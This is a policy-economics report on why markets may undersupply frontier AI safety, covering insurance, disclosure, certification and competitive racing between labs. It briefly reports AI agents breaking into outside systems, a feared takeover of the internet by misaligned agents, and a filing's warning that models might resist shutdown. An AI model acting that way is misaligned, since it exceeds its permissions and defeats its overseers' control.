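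For frontier AI, Trout sees the most promise in insurance against catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Managers tend to neglect dangers that are unlikely to materialize during the few years they hold a job, and startup founders are often optimistic. A premium charges the developer for a remote risk every year. In the $10 billion example, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be $80 million, and a developer that halved the risk could ask to pay $40 million. Insurers also have to plan for rare events. European rules, for instance, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't mind which of them wins the race, so it has no reason to let one skip a precaution to get ahead.

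The American nuclear industry is Trout's main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and its findings now affect the premiums that their jointly owned insurer charges. But the liability insurance that the operators already had from an ordinary insurer did not prevent the accident.

Very little insurance of this kind exists for AI. Trout expects current policies to pay for most small accidents, such as a chatbot's false statements, but they exclude failures of critical infrastructure and limit the payment on any one claim. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of the amount covered each year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Insurers probably wouldn't offer cover much above $500 million.

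Even the biggest commercial buyers, such as airlines and nuclear operators, can't get more than about $20 billion of cover. Adding that much to the developer's $50 billion in assets would raise its expected liability for the trillion-dollar accident from $400 million to $560 million a year, compared with expected harm of $10 billion a year. A trillion-dollar loss would also use up most of the roughly $1.1 trillion in spare capital behind all US property and casualty insurance.

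Insurance would do least to correct inability to pay among the largest developers. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay a $20 billion claim themselves. Trout thought a claim of that size would bankrupt many startups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. Those judgments rest on finances in mid-2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown a great deal since. Trout had earlier regarded inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that haste, overconfidence and neglected safety research matter more.

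An outside insurer could still make a rich developer more careful by correcting its optimism or insisting on precautions. But the largest companies can avoid outside insurers by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive has little reason to demand more care than the parent wants to take. Trout therefore proposes requiring a few developers to carry catastrophe insurance and barring captives from providing it.

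Trout's employer could gain from such a requirement, although it did not fund the research. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff give independent reasons for doubt. They found that cyber insurers often help clients by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information out of court, which reduces what the client has to pay without making anybody safer. They also expect insurers to find it very hard to tell safer AI companies from more dangerous ones. Trout accepts that this will be difficult and that insurers do badly with dangers nobody has thought of, such as the September 11 attacks. All the evidence comes from other industries, so the claim that insurers would improve AI safety is still a forecast.

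### When the victim is the customer

Trout finds much less market failure in ordinary product accidents, where the harm falls on the developer's own customers. For example, businesses are reluctant to use models for important work because models sometimes state falsehoods as fact. A developer that solved this problem would win many customers, so it has a strong reason to try even if nobody can sue. Public rankings show how often each model makes such errors. Insurers including Munich Re have begun to sell cover against AI failures, and some AI companies promise to pay their customers' legal costs in copyright disputes. It is hard to argue that the market is failing customers who can compare products and buy protection.

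In some markets, competition over safety can lead firms to spend too much on it. If products are close substitutes, a firm may add a precaution mainly to take customers from its rivals, and the precaution may cost more than the harm it prevents.

The exceptions are risks that customers can't see. Most users don't know what a developer does with their data, and some have had their delusions reinforced by a chatbot without noticing. A company that builds an AI system into its whole business may also be unable to foresee what could go wrong. If an audit finds a safety gap that harms only customers, the auditor should therefore look for evidence that customers are unaware of it before calling the gap a market failure.

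### Benefits to outsiders

AI also helps people who pay nothing for it. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, everyone who uses the software is safer. BGR mentions hopes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of such flaws. A drug company that uses AI to discover how a disease works may help its competitors' patients. These benefits are externalities too, and they lead companies to supply less AI than is best for society.

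Benefits to outsiders matter a great deal for a tax on AI as a whole. Suppose each unit of AI service does $3 of harm to outsiders and brings them $5 of benefits. A $3 tax would make the developer pay for the harm, but it would also discourage use that leaves outsiders $2 better off per unit. Based on the effects on outsiders alone, the government should subsidize the service, but if the benefits were only $1, it should tax the service at $2. Nobody has measured the harms or the benefits well enough to know whether the right tax is positive.

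A cheap safeguard can be worth requiring whether AI's benefits to outsiders are large or small. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.50 per unit and cuts the harm to outsiders from $3 to $1. The net gain is $1.50 per unit, whether the benefits to outsiders are $1 or $5. Those benefits matter only if the safeguard reduces how much AI people use. Say the extra cost cuts sales from 100 million units to 95 million. The net gain on the remaining units is $142.5 million. If the benefits to outsiders are $5 per unit, each of the 5 million lost units costs society at most $2.50, which is the $2 net benefit to outsiders plus up to $0.50 to the buyer. The total loss is at most $12.5 million, so the safeguard is still well worth requiring.

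The tax also may not make AI any safer. Economists distinguish how much people do something from how carefully they do it. A driver, for example, chooses both how many miles to drive and how carefully to drive them. A tax on computing power or sales affects only the amount. A developer that adds the safeguard pays the same tax as one that doesn't, so the tax gives neither a reason to add it. Trout makes a similar criticism of the US fund for oil spills, which raises most of its money from a fixed charge on every barrel. The fund can compensate victims, but a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

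The argument for the duty is weaker if the safeguard is expensive or slow. A requirement to delay every new model by six months would also delay the repaired software and the medical discoveries, and those losses would have to count against it.

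## Safety that customers, investors and governments cannot observe

Customers can punish a developer that puts them at risk only if they can tell which developers do. If they can't, a company can save money by dropping precautions that customers would have paid for. A safety gap can therefore be a market failure even when no bystander is in danger.

### What developers know that others do not

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that developers hold and governments need. The list includes plans for training runs, safety test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, and cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or weren't adopted. It also includes near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but didn't. Public databases of AI incidents don't track these.

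Outsiders know least about models that are not yet on sale, and developers may race harder when they have to guess at their rivals' progress. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If OpenAI had released the model and left those tests out of its report, customers could not easily have found out about the results. Developers also know where their security is weak and have good reason not to disclose it.

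Anyone can see when a developer rewrites a published safety commitment. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their commitments. It is much harder to see whether staff keep the commitments that remain. Even a break-in can stay hidden, as it did for almost three months in the Medicare case.

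Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) explains that a business choosing between models mostly has to rely on their performance and documentation. These may be enough to judge speed or accuracy, but they reveal little about rare accidents.

### Akerlof's argument in numbers

Suppose companies sell two versions of an AI service that buyers cannot tell apart. If they could, they would pay $100 a month for the safe version and $70 for the less safe one, which fails more often. The safe version costs $85 to supply and the less safe one costs $60, so each safe sale creates $15 of value and each less safe sale creates $10.

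If half the sellers are safe, the service is worth $85 on average, so buyers pay $85 and the safe sellers just cover their costs. If only 40% are safe, the average falls to $82. The safe sellers lose $3 on each sale, so they leave. Buyers realize that only the less safe version remains, and the price drops to $70. Society loses $5 a month for every customer who would otherwise have had the safe version.

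*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970), named after the slang for bad used cars, makes this argument with a more extreme example. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars with a quality below *p*, so the average quality is *p*/2 and buyers will pay only 3*p*/4. Because that is less than *p*, no car sells at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

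Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who can't change the quality of their cars, AI developers choose how careful to be. At a price of $85, a safe developer could drop its precautions, cut its costs to $60 and earn $25 a month instead of nothing. The temptation exists at any price, because dropping precautions always saves $25 and buyers don't notice. Even a market that starts with only safe sellers could therefore end with none. In Akerlof's terms, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, because it raises their average quality, and the seller who provides it gets very little.

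### What a certificate is worth

Now suppose an inspector can reliably certify the safe version. That version sells for $100 again and creates $15 of value, minus the cost of the certificate. Without the certificate, customers would get the less safe version, which creates $10 of value, so the certificate is worth having if it costs less than $5 per customer per month.

Much of an inspection's cost does not depend on how many customers a developer has. An inspection that costs $6 million a year comes to $2.50 a month per customer for a developer with 200,000 customers, but $10 for one with 50,000. At those costs, only the larger developer should buy the certificate.

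The larger developer would buy the certificate without a law requiring it, because it earns $12.50 per customer with the certificate and $10 if it drops its precautions and sells at $70. So when a worthwhile certificate is missing, we should look for a problem in the market for certificates. Perhaps buyers don't trust the inspector, or the developer won't give inspectors access.

Certificates can also waste money. Suppose that 60% of sellers are safe and no seller can quickly change how safe it is. The service sells for $88, safe sellers earn $3 and no seller leaves the market. But any safe seller could buy a certificate for $8, charge $100 and earn $7. Once all the safe sellers have done so, the uncertified price falls to $70. Customers get the same services as before, and the safe sellers have spent $8 per customer to take revenue from the unsafe ones. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim similarly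 conclude from a formal model that costly certification can leave society worse off, because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods, which can drive out some good producers.

A warranty is sometimes a cheaper form of proof. Suppose the safe version never fails, while failures of the less safe version cost a customer $30 a month on average, which explains the difference in value. A safe seller can promise to pay for every failure, charge $100 and earn $15. A less safe seller that made the same promise would collect $100, spend $60 on the service and pay out $30, leaving $10. It earns the same amount without the promise, so it gains nothing by copying. But a warranty works only if customers notice a failure and can trace it to the product. Dranove and Jin (2010) observe in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that hospitals almost never offer warranties, because patients struggle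 to judge their care even afterwards.

### Why silence does not always look bad

Sellers who can prove their quality for free may do so without an inspector or a law. Suppose four developers offer services worth $100, $90, $80 and $70. If all stay silent, buyers pay the average of $85. The best developer therefore proves its quality and charges $100, which cuts the average for the other three to $80. The second then gains by proving that its service is worth $90. That cuts the average for the last two to $75, so the third proves its quality too. Buyers can conclude that the developer still silent is the worst.

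Economists call this process unraveling. Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence, mainly from healthcare, education and finance, and found that unraveling often doesn't happen. There are several reasons to expect it to fail for frontier AI.

**Buyers can't check the claims.** Unraveling requires proof, and any developer can say that it tested its model thoroughly.

**A developer that reports no test result may not have one.** If buyers can't tell whether a developer ran a test, one with a bad result can look the same as one that never ran it. A developer may then prefer not to run the test. Paid certifiers don't necessarily solve this problem. In the model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a certifier's most profitable scheme leaves some sellers without evidence about their own product, and disclosure is only partial.

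**Some details are dangerous to publish.** An account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, or of a hole in a company's security, could help an attacker. Careful developers keep such details secret too, so buyers can't tell from a developer's silence whether it is careful. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would see the details of training and planned models. Governments, independent experts and developers that file their own reports would see information about risks and safeguards. All recipients would need security good enough to protect what they receive.

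**Disclosure can cost a good company money.** A published risk can become evidence in a lawsuit. The economist V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author show that better information can also make buyers more sensitive to price, which intensifies competition, so even the seller of a high-quality product may prefer not to disclose.

**Buyers may not care about harm to others.** Suppose a further precaution costs $10 per customer per month and prevents $2 of harm to the customer and $30 of harm to strangers. A perfect certificate would let the developer charge only $2 more, so the developer would still not take the precaution.

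In that last case the safety gap remains even though everybody is fully informed. Information protects customers, but it helps with an externality only indirectly, by making lawsuits and new laws more likely. To tell the two failures apart, we can ask whether customers would pay for the safeguard if they could verify it. If so, hidden information is probably the cause, and disclosure or certification may be enough. If they wouldn't, and most of the benefit would go to outsiders, the remedy has to be liability or a requirement.

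### What companies choose to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their main general-purpose model. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

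The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the scores are hard to compare directly because the researchers made the latest test harder, replacing 55 of the 100 items and leaving only 9 unchanged. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged 49.

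The fall in cooperation is better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, had published the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model but did not in 2025.

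The pattern of disclosure fits the theory fairly well. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, which help to sell it. Only four published tests of its risks when they released it, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM gave enough detail for others to repeat its risk tests. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored 68 on average, while the other nine scored 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products.

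Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities and less on industry-wide incentives. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so IBM has fewer valuable secrets and probably fewer dangerous ones. We can't infer that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much without doing more harm to their business. The index also measures publication, not safety. A company gets the same point for reporting how much water it used in training as for reporting its risk tests.

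A legal duty to disclose may not change much unless somebody enforces it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. Some much smaller developers had published one, and four of the five summaries the researchers assessed were good enough. Penalties under the Act did not start until August 2026, so the larger companies had risked little by waiting.

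### Insurers, certifiers, large buyers and investors

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that four groups with money at stake could make developers safer. Each group can do so only under certain conditions.

| Remedy | Why a developer would respond | What it needs | When it protects outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Careful firms pay lower premiums | Insurers who can observe precautions and estimate losses | When the developer is liable |
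| Certification | Customers trust a certified product | A clear standard, access, and a certifier willing to fail its clients | When the standard covers outsiders and someone rewards passing it |
| Procurement | A large buyer makes safety a condition of sale | Bargaining power and the skill to check | When the buyer asks for it |
| Investor checks | Safer firms raise money more cheaply | Comparable information about risk | When the harm would cost the company money |

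In the paper's insurance example, rising premiums led commercial property owners to install new roofs. A roof is much easier to inspect than an AI model. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could lead all of them to file claims at once.

The paper's example of certification is Zoom, the video-call company, which hired outside security firms after its weaknesses became public during the pandemic and then improved its encryption. Zoom had a strong reason to act because its own users were at risk and already knew about the problem. A developer whose weaknesses are still secret has less reason to hire outside reviewers. The certifier's incentives also matter, because sellers often pay for their own certificates. Dranove and Jin write that before the 2008 financial crisis, bond-rating agencies rated firms as sound while seeming to ignore the risk to the whole financial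 system.

Procurement is the most promising of the four for reducing harm to outsiders, because a government can demand protection for people outside the contract. The US military, with a budget of $916 billion, already sets safety and reporting conditions that its suppliers follow. But a developer with enough private customers could refuse the terms, and Tomei and colleagues warn that the cost of compliance can shut out smaller suppliers.

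Investors are the hardest case. The paper describes how they value a risky project with a formula:

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

Here *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how uncertain the return is, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $100 million and an uncertainty of $40 million, and the investor's *λ* is 0.5. The project is then worth $80 million to the investor. If convincing evidence about safety halved the uncertainty, the project would be worth $90 million, so the developer could gain by spending up to $10 million on that evidence. But the formula leaves out harm to strangers unless the company expects to pay for it, as the paper acknowledges.

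After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP lost $105 billion of its market value and spent $65 billion on cleanup and settlements. Investors pressed it to disclose more about its risks. They had not prevented the accident, and they might have cared much less if BP had not had to pay.

In October 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly complained in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise vast sums without filing the reports that listed companies must. They wanted regulators to require prompt reports of serious AI failures. A year later, Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public and devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX had devoted 38 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback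 from runaway AI*.

Investors can learn little about safety from the length of the list, because a company can get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk but rarely for including too many. Anthropic warns in the filing that models might resist shutdown or break into other companies' systems, but investors can't tell from this how likely either event is, or whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, investors who rely on the filing could misjudge Anthropic in either direction.

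Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. They think all four remedies depend on developers reporting the same facts in the same form, such as how often incidents happen and how much computing power goes to each kind of work. A voluntary standard might not achieve this, because the developers with the worst records have the least reason to adopt it. This is a reason to make a few safety disclosures compulsory and have somebody check them.

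## Competition for speed and the undersupply of safety research

A developer that pays for all the harm it does to outsiders and hides nothing from its customers may still test a new model too briefly, because a rival would use the extra weeks to get ahead. It may also decline to fund safety research that the rival could copy. Both problems come from competition, but a rule that corrects one may not correct the other. Rushed testing is harder to diagnose than underfunded research, because companies are supposed to compete hard, and one that wanted to hurry anyway can blame its rivals.

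### Why fear of catastrophe may not slow a developer

Some of the people building frontier AI warn of disasters that would ruin their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Anthropic released two more generations of models in the next two months. This may be rational if one company can remove only a small part of the danger on its own.

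Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both go slowly, 10% if one races and 12% if both do. Two equally fast developers each have a 50% chance of winning the market, while one that races alone has a 90% chance. Multiplying the chance of survival by the chance of winning gives what a developer can expect to earn (all figures are invented):

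| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer goes slowly | $490 billion | $90 billion |
| Developer races | $810 billion | $440 billion |

Both developers speed up, as they would in a race with no risk of catastrophe, and each expects $440 billion instead of the $490 billion it would expect if both went slowly. The risk of catastrophe does little to deter them, because a developer whose rival is racing already faces a 10% risk, and racing too raises that risk only to 12%. The developer would hold back while its rival raced only if its own racing raised the risk to more than 82%.

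*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states more generally that a loss that would hit the winner and the loser alike does not affect a company's decision whether to move first. In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, companies may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. As the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, a catastrophe would hurt a company just as much if it had dropped out, so the company may as well stay in and try to win.

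### How strong the pull of the prize might be

Gan (2026) quantifies this pressure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A faster lab has less time to learn how to make its models safe, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

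To see when a lab would accept a further month's delay, suppose that each lab is worth $100 billion if it survives and that the winner of the race gets another $300 billion. (The ratio is Gan's, but the dollar amounts are invented.) Each of three equal labs then expects $200 billion. Finishing a month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 35.0%, which is worth $5 billion, or 2.5% of what it expects. Getting the money a month earlier is worth another 0.25%. A month's delay therefore costs the lab 2.75% of what it expects, and the lab will wait only if waiting improves its chance of survival by at least that proportion.

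But each lab creates only a third of the danger, so its delay brings only a third of the safety that a joint delay would bring. The labs therefore keep speeding up until a month's delay by all of them would save three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. With *N* labs, they stop where the hazard saved by a month's delay equals

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival (7.5%), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). A saving of 1% in hazard raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 50.5%. Of the 8.3%, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.50 from the harm to the other two labs that each lab ignores, and 7.5 from the prize. If a common rule set the same pace for all three labs, no lab would lose its place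 by waiting, and the rule would reflect the danger to all of them. The labs would then stop at 0.25%.

| | Hazard a month's delay must save | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates, but the prize remains | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
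| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting 3.1% into Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.)

These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. The 7.5% figure for the prize is the least reliable. Gan assumes that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, then sets the prize's sensitivity to speed at the level that produces this result. The 7.5% therefore covers whatever discounting and shared harm leave unexplained, including any other reason labs might have for hurrying.

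One such reason is a belief that the risk is small. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and shared harm are enough to push the labs past 50% without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. A developer that agreed with that estimate might hurry even if no rival could overtake it. We therefore need to know how much risk a developer thinks it is running before we blame a race for a safety gap.

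### How much of the risk comes from the prize

The share of the risk that Gan attributes to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Taking away the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, a drop equal to 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger its research creates, that alone cuts the risk to 33%, and taking away the prize then accounts for only the last 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger needs to see three times as much danger before it gives up a chance at the prize.

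| Share of the difference due to the prize | If the full-speed risk is 75% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Prize taken away first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize taken away second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of risk, shared harm matters more on average than the prize, which affects the choice of remedy. In the 75% case, making each lab liable for the danger it creates for the other two would leave a 33% risk, because the labs would still be competing for the prize.

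A lab that slows to the pace of the common rule by itself achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Its rivals still devote 35% of computing power to research, down from 50%, and the risk falls to 57%.

Requiring more safety research would, on its own, leave the risk high. In the model, if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Five times as much computing power produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast, and the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising capability research to 75%. With a common rule on speed, the same share for safety would cut the risk to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to have little effect on the race.

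The labs probably react too strongly in this part of the model. They spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on capability, which leaves none for customers. Gan leaves out the revenue they would lose, and that loss would stop any real company well before that point.

The common rule is also extreme, because it nearly halts capability research and makes the takeoff 51 months longer. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47%. A 69-month takeoff also may not be the right pace for society, because Gan's rule maximizes the value of the labs and ignores both the public's losses in a catastrophe and what customers lose by waiting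 for better AI.

### When rivals might hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it, but real companies watch one another, so one could hold back for as long as its rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

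Suppose, again with invented figures, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% and cuts its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the yearly risk from outpacing it is the same however far ahead the firms get. Racing then gives each firm an extra half-year of development every year. If both race, this extra development raises each firm's profits by half of the difference between 20% and 10%, or 5% a year. If the yearly risk is below 5%, both firms gain by racing and will not pace themselves.

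A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 20%, or 10% a year. So between 5% and 10%, each firm will race if it expects the other to race. Pacing by both is also stable in this range, because both firms earn more that way as long as neither starts racing. Above 10%, a leading firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

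Both firms may race even though both would prefer not to, but only when the risk is in the middle range. If the risk is lower, they race because they are jointly better off doing so, and neither would gain from an agreement to slow down together. The public might still want them to slow down because a disaster would hurt other people too, but the market failure would then be an externality. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate which range frontier AI is in.

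In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever in response. The threat works only if breaches are detected quickly. If a firm can hide a new model for six months, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival responds, and longer delays make this more tempting. Companies do use new models internally for months before selling them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Even an audit that found nothing wrong could help stop a race by showing each developer that the others were keeping their word.

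Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan partly because they assume a different source of danger. In their model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a leader that stops can remove the risk until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, every lab's research is dangerous, so if one lab stops, the other two still create risk. The 2026 incidents fit Gan's assumption somewhat better, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems.

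### The number of rivals

According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that as more firms enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Gan gets a similar result. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three would put in 50%, and four or five would put in all the computing power they didn't have to spend on safety, raising the risk to 81%. With each extra competitor, a lab has one more rival to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

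Gan's calculation assumes that five labs together are no more dangerous than two working at the same pace. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the labs may slow down as their number grows. But the total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan tried.

Gan's result doesn't make mergers a good safety policy, because fewer developers would probably charge higher prices, and the model doesn't include prices. It is more useful for interpreting audits. If an audit finds a missing precaution, a race is more likely to be the cause when four companies are a few months apart than when one has a secure lead.

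The two models differ on whether rivals slow down when one firm does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, and that this can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, when one lab slows a little, rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what the labs are worth without it, and speed up if it is small. With the main values Gan uses, rivals change their pace only if the lab slows a lot.

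### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little risk by lowering its own safeguards. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes, applied only if every rival did the same.

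These clauses show that the companies expect competitive pressure, but not that the pressure causes a market failure. If a rival has already released a model that helps anyone make a dangerous virus, a safeguard that stops a second model from giving the same help may prevent very little harm. The safeguard could then fail a cost-benefit test even if the developer bore the full cost of any harm its model caused. This reasoning is weaker for accidents, because the risk that a rival's agents escape from a test does not reduce the harm a developer's own agents would cause if they escaped.

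A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stay slow because each threatens to race if the other does. That threat works because racing would hurt the rival. Dropping safeguards against misuse would mostly hurt the public, so threatening to do so gives a rival less reason to hold back.

Employees describe the pressure too. In a July 2026 statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people at frontier companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it if necessary. Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic needed ever better models to justify the multi-trillion-dollar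 valuations at which they planned to sell shares.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by promising to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was international coordination. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

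A company in a race would behave roughly this way, acting alone where it would lose little of its lead and asking for a common rule where it might lose a lot. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues interpret such requests this way too, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each company. But a company that wanted rules to burden smaller competitors would say the same things, so conduct that costs it money is better evidence than its statements.

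### What Anthropic's delay gave up

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

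Anthropic would probably lose much less than six weeks in the race, because its researchers can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. By Gan's figures, finishing two or three days later would reduce a lab's expected value by about 0.2%, compared with nearly 4% for six weeks.

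Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. Olle Häggström, a critic of the company, calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The 14-day rule may still matter more than the six weeks, because it applies to every new model. The two estimates in the table use the AI Futures Project's model and assume that the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff.

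| Waiting period | Lifland: delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*: delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 5 months | Not estimated |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants Congress to impose the 60- to 90-day version on every frontier developer. Even that is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that he thought could greatly reduce the danger.

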